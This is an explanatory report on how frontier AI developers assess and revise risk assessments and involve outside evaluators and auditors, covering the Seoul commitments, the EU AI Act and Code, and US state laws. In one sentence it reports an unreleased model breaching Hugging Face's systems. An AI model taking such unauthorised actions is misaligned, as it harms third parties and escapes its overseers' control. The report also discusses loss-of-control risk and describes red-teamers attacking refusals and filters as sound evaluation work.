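# Improving AI risk assessment over time and involving outside parties in it

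## What AI risk assessment is and why outsiders take part

AI risk assessment means identifying the serious harms an AI model could cause, estimating how likely and how severe they are, and deciding whether they are acceptable. Much of it falls to frontier developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They concentrate on the largest harms, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. In 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea obtained promises from these companies that, beyond assessing each model, they would keep improving their risk assessment methods and explain what part governments, academics, civil society and the public play in the assessment.

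### From a feared harm to a release decision

The steps in AI risk assessment come from older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes them from general risk management standards. After some planning, an organisation identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, decides which it can accept, and reduces the rest. Most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose models, so frontier developers have no settled procedure to copy.

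To see how the steps connect, suppose a company has trained a model that writes software unusually well. In the first step, identification, its staff ask who could do harm with the model and how. One answer is a criminal with little training who wants to break into a hospital's network, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. To complete this step, the staff write down what he would need to do: find a weak point in the network, write code that exploits it, and reach the records before anyone notices.

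Analysis begins with a test in which the staff build a copy of a hospital network, give the model ordinary hacking tools and count how many steps in an attack it completes without help. Even if it completes them all, the staff can't estimate the risk until they judge how many criminals would try such an attack, how much the model adds to what those criminals could already do, and how many lives and how much money would be lost if a hospital were locked out of its systems.

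The company then decides whether to release the model. Before the test, it set a rule that it would not release a model that can carry out the whole intrusion unless safeguards stop people from using it that way. So it trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter, and pays skilled attackers to try to get past both. If the attackers keep succeeding, the company can strengthen the safeguards and test again, restrict the model to selected customers, or hold it back. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes much the same cycle of testing, fixing and retesting in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

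The test on the copied network and the attack on the safeguards are both model evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Evaluations are only one source of evidence for a risk assessment, and a limited one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results are informative outside the test settings.

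The limit the company set beforehand belongs in its safety framework, a written policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when they reach a stated level. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) divides these frameworks into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

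*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the limits in a framework should work. The company first states its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. It then picks a measurable proxy for the level of risk (a key risk indicator) and another for the strength of the safeguards (a key control indicator). If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or the company pauses. In the hospital case, the risk indicator is the model's success on the copied network, and the control indicator is how often the safeguards stop the hired attackers. The company also needs an argument that safeguards of the required strength keep the remaining risk within its tolerance. Nobody can check that argument without a stated tolerance, and all twelve companies in the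 study scored below 25% on stating one.

A risk report is a developer's written case that the risks from one of its models, or from its models together, are acceptable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "Model Report". The report for the invented model would contain the test results, a description of the safeguards and the reasoning that led to release. The "system card" that companies often publish with a new model may contain some of this, though NPR found that there can be little detail about how a company reached its results.

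### The two expectations in the Seoul commitments

Several companies had been publishing safety frameworks since September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Sixteen companies jointly promised to do so on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, by agreeing to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to the news service MLex (2025).

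The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Late that year, METR counted twelve published frameworks in its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, had published none, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI.

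*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, contains eight commitments. In the first four, companies agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and follow a set process if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, they promise not to develop or deploy the model.

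Under Commitment V, signatories will "continually invest in advancing their ability to implement commitments i-iv", which covers risk assessment, the definition of thresholds and the effectiveness of safeguards. They will also keep checking whether their safeguards suffice, and will contribute to and take account of best practice, international standards and the science of AI risk. In the hospital case, this would mean replacing the copied network once every new model gets through it, because the test could no longer show which models are more dangerous.

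The text gives no amount, date or measure for any of this. One early reader checked which companies already complied with the eight paragraphs, but skipped V as too general to evaluate. That seems right for the promise to invest, since hiring one researcher would satisfy it. Outsiders can more easily check a sentence in the preamble, which lets companies change their approach as the science develops but requires them to announce the change publicly and give reasons. Anyone can compare two versions of a framework and look for the reasons. Stelling and colleagues did so and found revisions that had weakened commitments without clear justification.

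In Commitment VIII, signatories promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in judging the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. In the hospital case, assessing risk means asking whether the model can break into the network. Assessing adequacy means asking whether the company set its limit in the right place and required enough of its safeguards. Assessing adherence means asking whether the company ran the test and held the model back as promised. Because a company can follow a poor framework faithfully or break a good one, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, separate "compliance reviews" from "adequacy reviews".

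Because of the words "if at all", commitment VIII requires developers to explain outside involvement but not to have any. A developer that wrote "nobody outside the company takes part" would satisfy its wording. Other passages go further. The signatories affirm external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its faults, as a current best practice that they will implement. Under commitment I, their assessments should consider evaluations by independent parties and home governments "as appropriate". Under VII, they should share some details that they cannot publish with trusted bodies, also "as appropriate".

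At the Bletchley summit, six months before Seoul, four major developers had made a firmer promise to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK's AI institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The EU and California have since written safety frameworks into law.

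### Who the outsiders are

AI security institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, are government bodies that test advanced models. A company can show them material it would not publish, and they can draw on what their governments know about weapons and hostile states.

Independent evaluators bring technical skill, often in a single field. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology, and METR studies how far they can act on their own. Commercial firms have also become involved. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Specialist evaluators can think of tests that a model's developers missed and can measure a capability more precisely.

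Auditors check whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether the developer follows its own framework and the law. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review whether a company follows its framework, using ratings based on their own judgment as of May 2025.

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
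|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The firms that know most about frontier AI had the least practice in compliance reviewing, while the accountants had the most practice but knew the least about frontier AI. A joint team would cover both gaps, but it would need a more complicated contract and leave some doubt about who is responsible for a mistake.

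Academics can work on evaluation methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex. Civil society organisations can publicly compare companies and press for rules where voluntary adoption stalls. Neither group always needs special access. For example, Stelling and colleagues, writing for the non-profit SaferAI, judged twelve companies' frameworks from the published texts, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and a company that adopted every best practice of its peers would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies promise on paper, which may be more or less than what they do.

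People a model could harm have a different kind of knowledge. Staff at a real hospital know what happens on a ward when the records lock, and the people who wrote the invented test may not. Those who could be harmed also have a stake in how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

### Reasons for involving outsiders

A developer that assesses its own model is judging a product it wants to sell. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compare this to companies "checking their own homework", a practice with a poor record in other industries. Readers of a published assessment can rarely tell under what conditions the company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would only partly help, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They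 propose that an auditor see the confidential material and publish a conclusion others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

A company's own directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may also not know whether the people in charge of the framework are following it. Homewood and colleagues cite auditing research in which employees worked better when they expected an audit and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. That evidence comes from other industries, and nobody has shown that the effects are as large in AI companies. The need for some check is easier to document, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read scored zero on internal audit.

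Outside assessment can also build trust, including among competing developers. Some developers define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. If a neutral party proved that a competitor applies its safeguards, developers might feel less pressure to release a model before testing it. Customers, investors and insurers also have uses for such proof.

### Reasons for caution

Outsiders who see how a company protects its models could leak that knowledge or store it carelessly. Anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has the model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a faulty setting during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can lower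 the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, keeping documents in a guarded room and splitting duties among reviewers. A review may also uncover weaknesses the company had overlooked.

Reviews cost money and staff time, and because part of the cost is fixed, they burden small developers most. They also take time before a release. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days, but one evaluator told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice. A developer racing its competitors has a reason to resist the longer period.

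Companies in finance and computer security routinely bear these burdens. A wrong verdict is more serious, because it can leave the public worse informed than no verdict at all. Reviewers may be lenient to keep a large client. Employees may withhold information because they fear their managers, or because a record that the company knew of a danger could be used against it in court. Reviewers can also only check whether a company has done what its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development. If the company in the hospital case had promised only to consider delaying its model, it could have released the model the next day, and an honest reviewer would have had to report that it had complied.

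## Working out what a developer is required to do

Regulators require outside testing from some developers, while others have only promised it. A developer has a binding duty if a public authority can penalise it for a breach. Breaking a voluntary commitment, such as those companies made in Seoul, carries no legal penalty. A bill creates no duty until legislators pass it, and a plan announced in an executive's speech creates none until someone carries it out.

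Commitments that a developer makes voluntarily can become legally binding. California, for example, requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

Working out which rules apply to a developer starts with four facts: how much computing power it used to train its largest model, how much revenue it and its affiliates have, where it offers the model, and what it has signed. Regulators measure computing power in operations, the individual calculations a computer makes during training. The EU's stricter duties start at 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and the American state laws start at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore subject to the EU's stricter duties but not the state laws. California's count includes later fine-tuning, so a model can pass the threshold after its original training ends.

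The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Improving assessment | Outside parties | Applies from | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Tests must reflect the state of the art | Commission may test models itself | August 2025 | Commission, since August 2026; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
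| EU Code (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Regular framework reviews | Outside evaluators must test, with two exceptions | August 2025 | Commission, through the Act |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Yearly review, with reasons for changes | Developer describes its use of them | January 2026 | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation |
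| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | None | State designates verifiers and registers auditors | 2028 and 2029 | State of California |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in SB 53 | Framework duties close to SB 53's | No compulsory audit | January 2027 | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Yearly review from 2028 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027, in stages | Civil penalties |
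| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers | Federal minimum for frameworks | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest | Not law | Would be federal and state attorneys general |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six companies | Internal controls | External auditor | September 2026 | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Systems above 10²⁶ operations | Assessment throughout a system's life | Results go to the science ministry | January 2026 | Ministry; fines up to 30 million won |
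| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could sway opinion | Test questions kept current | Regulator receives the assessment | August 2023 | Cyberspace regulator |
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Twenty companies | Commitment V | Commitment VIII | May 2024 | None |

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. They must also attack their own models to find faults, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Because evaluation methods improve, the "state of the art" requirement obliges providers to keep improving theirs. If every new model gets through the copied hospital network, a company that still relies on that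 test in 2027 will struggle to argue that it meets the standard.

Article 55 does not require the company to have outsiders run the tests. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate".

The EU Code goes further, requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). There are two exceptions. A company can skip the external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but then it must treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also defines who is qualified and sets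 a review cycle for frameworks.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission in some other way. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still binds it. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

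The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, but it has been able to since 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also start an evaluation after a warning from the EU's panel of scientific advisers. The provider must give access to the model, which may include the source code, and refusing is itself an offence. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require safeguards or take the model off the market. The largest fine for a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover would be $300 million. The Commission must consider commitments made under the Code when it sets a fine.

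Models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so two models from the same company can have different deadlines.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach ten subjects, including "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The summary must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that involved none can comply by saying so.

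The law requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This gives legal force to the Seoul preamble's promise to announce and explain changes, though a developer may still weaken its framework as long as it gives a reason.

The definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the model does one of a few things. One of these is carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". In the hospital case, a criminal who lets the model attack the network on its own could create such a risk. If he directs each step, the attack probably falls outside the definition, however many patients it harms. The EU Code doesn't have this gap, because it lists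 offensive cyber capability among the risks that signatories must always assess.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that a company could comply while admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks, and could drop any commitment by publishing an updated policy. The law's wording supports this. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, so a company that promises a test and skips it risks a penalty, though a small one. An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

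California has since begun regulating those who assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes two laws from the state's 2026 session. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Organisations that want the title must obtain it by 2028. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire a verification organisation or an auditor. Connecticut has a pilot scheme that can select up to five verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether such organisations would be useful.

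New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Earlier accounts of the bill, including the one by Americans for Responsible Innovation, are therefore a poor guide to the current law. The main differences from SB 53 are a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, where California allows 15 days, and a new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A bill before the New York State Senate would add an outside verifier to check whether a large developer follows its framework.

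Illinois has already passed such a requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Much of the text copies California's law, but from 1 January 2028 a large developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

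Homewood and colleagues would call this a compliance review rather than an adequacy review, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

It is worth checking the law's start dates in the statute as well as in summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules as beginning in January 2027, and the framework and audit as beginning a year later. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the 2028 date for the framework and the audit, but does not delay the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to publish a report with each new model. Read literally, those duties also begin in January 2027, even though part of the model report is supposed to summarise assessments made under a framework that need not exist until 2028.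 A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date and ask the state to confirm it.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws of this kind (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

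### The federal bill and the White House accord

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act would do the most for outside assessment. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after the bill was referred to two committees that day.

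The bill places more duties on larger developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts the middle tier at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. These developers would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and undergo a yearly compliance audit. In the top tier, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

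This would address the main complaint about SB 53, because a company could no longer comply by describing a worthless framework. But the benefit test would be hard to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug research against risks such as a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, and experts could reasonably disagree about both.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it could apply to the hospital case even if the criminal stayed in control. Kalkar and colleagues say the bill requires an assessment of large developers every six months, but the sponsors' summary lists a yearly audit for large developers and "ongoing" assessment for the very largest.

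As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses in the November elections, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, though Broadband Breakfast found that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Any version will have to be introduced in the next Congress, because unfinished bills lapse when the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

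Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the rules from November, lists it among the administration's voluntary measures. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no regulator or court can enforce it. A signatory that broke its commitment by never appointing the auditor would not be breaking the law.

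### Commitments outside the United States and the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is the closest thing to a frontier law outside the West. Companies whose systems used at least 10²⁶ operations in training must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life and send the results to the science ministry. They do not have to involve independent evaluators. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to collect any fines for at least a year.

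China's binding rules concern services offered to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the cyberspace regulator. The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside body. A 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the company must keep up to date. This duty to update tests is more concrete than any in the American state laws, but the questions deal mostly with banned content, discrimination and privacy, so they would reveal little about a model's ability to break into a hospital's computer systems.

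Chinese developers have made voluntary promises about severe risks. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance in December 2024. They agreed to test their models for safety, including by red-teaming, but the commitments carry no legal penalty.

In the UK, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. The G7 countries recommended a mix of internal and independent external testing in a voluntary code they adopted in 2023, and the OECD publishes reports from companies that follow the code.

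### What the companies' own frameworks promise

California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so the frameworks' exact wording matters. Charnock and colleagues quote what three developers promise on outside evaluation. Anthropic commits in its Responsible Scaling Policy to having evaluations conducted "internally and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations in its risk assessments, also "as appropriate". OpenAI commits in its Preparedness Framework to working with third parties on independent evaluations "when available and feasible".

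"As appropriate" leaves nearly every decision to the developer, including which models outsiders test, for which risks, and whether a given release needs an outside test at all. The phrase comes with no standard for judging these decisions, so an auditor would find it very hard to show a breach.

OpenAI's wording is somewhat firmer because it makes outside evaluation the default and gives the reasons for skipping it. An auditor could ask whether METR or SecureBio was available in the month before a release and compare the answer with what OpenAI did. But the developer partly controls both whether evaluators are available and whether a test is feasible. It can make evaluators unavailable by giving them too little notice, and the feasibility of a test depends on the access and money it provides.

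Some discretion is reasonable, because there may be no outside group with the security clearance to test for a particular weapons risk, and a minor update may not justify a month's work. The EU Code handles these problems with exceptions that someone can check. To use one, a company must have searched early for an evaluator or must show that the model is as safe as an earlier one. A developer could put similar conditions in its own framework and promise to publish the reason each time it goes without an outside test. The loose wording matters less for models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell in the EU, since all three have signed the Code.

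In September 2026, two chief executives made commitments that go beyond their companies' frameworks. Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access to its systems and staff. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment for OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which doesn't commit either company to anything.

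These commitments are just announcements until the companies act on them. SB 53 bars false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so an executive could cause legal trouble by claiming that evaluators were already at work when they were not. A sincere plan that later falls through is much harder to challenge, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If Anthropic or OpenAI wrote the commitment into its framework, California could enforce it, at least until the company published a revised framework.

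### One developer on 1 January 2027

Suppose the company in the hospital case is based in California, takes in $10 billion a year and trained its model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to release the model in January 2027 across the United States and the EU. It has signed the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and in its framework it promises outside evaluation "as appropriate".

The EU sets the strictest condition. As a signatory, the company must have outside evaluators test the model unless one of the two exceptions applies, and the wording of its own framework does not exempt it. It must also send the Commission a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale. If it had not signed, it could propose another way of meeting Article 55, but the Commission might reject the proposal and order its own evaluation.

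In California the company already has to follow its published framework, review it every year and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of AI. When it releases the new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state the extent to which outsiders took part. Similar duties begin in New York that morning. In Illinois the company may not develop, deploy or operate the model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. If thieves stole the model and someone died as a result, the company would have 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois, and 15 days to tell California.

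SB 813 and AB 1405 place no duty on the company, and the FRONTIER Act is not law. The company promised in its Seoul commitments to explain what part outsiders play. If it sold the model only in the United States, no law in the table would require it to let an independent evaluator test the model before release.

A year later, Illinois will require the company to have an auditor check whether it has followed its framework, so during 2027 the company should decide what records would prove that each promised test took place. The words "as appropriate" will make this harder, because the company will want to show the auditor why it thought an outside test unnecessary, and it can do that only if someone wrote the reason down at the time.

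## Scheduling reassessment and revising the safety framework

A risk assessment describes a model as it was when its developer tested it. Afterwards, the developer may connect the model to new tools, people may use it in ways nobody planned, and researchers may find better tests. So a developer needs one schedule for reassessing each model and another for reviewing its safety framework.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers both reassessment schedules and framework revisions in detail. Measure 1.2 covers testing, Measure 1.3 the framework and Measure 7.6 the Model Report. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

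### Light tests during development and a full assessment before release

Under Measure 1.2, a company keeps assessing a model throughout its life but doesn't repeat the whole assessment each time. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated ones, at "trigger points" that it picks in advance, such as a date, an amount of computing power used in training, a new stage of development or a wider group of users. The framework must describe and justify these trigger points. The Code's strict quality rules for evaluations don't apply to the lighter tests, so they are easier to run often.

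The company in the hospital case might run an automated version of its copied-network test each time it doubles the computing power spent on training, and again before it lets its own staff or a first group of customers use the model. If the model completes three of ten attack steps at one of these points and eight at the next, the company should test more widely or more deeply, or begin a full assessment early. Monitoring of a released model, or news of a serious incident, can prompt the same response.

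A full assessment covers every step from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. The company must complete it before putting the model on the market, and repeat it when the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. The company can reuse any part that is still valid. For example, if the only change is a new hacking tool, it may be able to keep its biology results.

The Code doesn't fix the number of trigger points or the distance between them, so a company could try to justify very few. But the company must also estimate in its framework when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached, and give the assumptions behind the estimate. If it expects such a model in March, it would struggle to defend a first trigger point in June.

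OpenAI uses a comparable system, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has three stages (research, use by OpenAI employees and release to customers) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next. Those reviews catch changes in who uses a model, but a long training run can also change what the model can do within a single stage, so triggers based on time or computing power are still useful.

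### Reviewing the framework

Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the model's release. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. These grounds include a planned change in how the company builds models, safeguards that are losing their effect, and a serious incident or a near miss, meaning a situation that could have become a serious incident. The incident may involve another company's model if the two models are similar. In July 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave every signatory with a comparable model reason to ask whether its own framework would have prevented such a breach.

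The company judges adequacy by asking whether its methods suit the risks of its models, given how it builds and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. It judges adherence by listing each time it failed to follow the framework, explaining why, and planning how to prevent another failure. In the hospital case, the adequacy review might conclude that the copied network will be too easy for the models due next year. The adherence review might find that staff skipped a trigger-point test in May because the servers were busy.

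The company then updates the framework without undue delay and adds a changelog, a dated list of what it changed and why. Within five business days of approving the new version, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction between adequacy and compliance for outside reviewers, but under Measure 1.3 the company reviews itself. The company doesn't have to send the review to the AI Office, though the office can ask for records of the key decisions.

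General management standards describe much the same cycle but set fewer fixed dates. NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under Govern 1.5, an organisation plans periodic reviews of its risk management and decides how often to hold them. Under Manage 4.2, it builds measurable improvement work into updates of its AI systems and regularly consults interested parties.

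ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year for managing AI within an organisation, is closer to Measure 1.3. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals or when significant changes occur. Clause 10.1 requires it to keep improving the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness of its management system, and clause 10.2 requires it to correct failures to meet the system's requirements and address their causes. A company that follows this standard already has routines for reviewing adequacy and adherence. But the company chooses its own intervals and methods, and neither standard requires it to keep up with the latest research on testing AI models.

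### Updating the Model Report as methods improve

A company's Model Report must name the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the model's risks would fail. The company in the hospital case might argue that its model can't carry out a whole intrusion because it loses track of the attack after an hour. It would then name "the model can work for longer than an hour" as one of these conditions. If an upgrade removes the limit, Measure 7.6 requires a new report.

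Other grounds for an update include new tools, a change in how customers use the model, and incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. When the company upgrades the model, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before it sells the upgrade. For events outside its control, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this.

A company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

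Measure 7.6 also requires an update when better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the reasons for accepting a model's risks. A company may therefore have to reassess a model that hasn't changed. Suppose a university publishes a test network with defenders who respond to attacks, and models that failed to break into static versions of the network learn to break into this one by watching the defenders. The company's old result would no longer be good evidence that its model is safe.

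The Code's requirement for "state of the art" methods works in the same way. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as the best at a given time. They define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company that only matches its competitors may therefore not meet the requirement. The standard also rises as research advances, without any amendment to the Code.

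The Code allows a simpler method if it can conclusively rule out a risk, and treats a more efficient method with equal or better results as an advance. But it doesn't specify who decides which methods are at the forefront, and a new test isn't necessarily better. Signatories must be able to show the AI Office why they chose a method. The easiest way to prepare is to write a short dated note for each important test, recording what alternatives existed and why the company rejected them.

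Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a similar schedule. The company publishes a risk report covering all its public models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated AI research.

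### One model's first year

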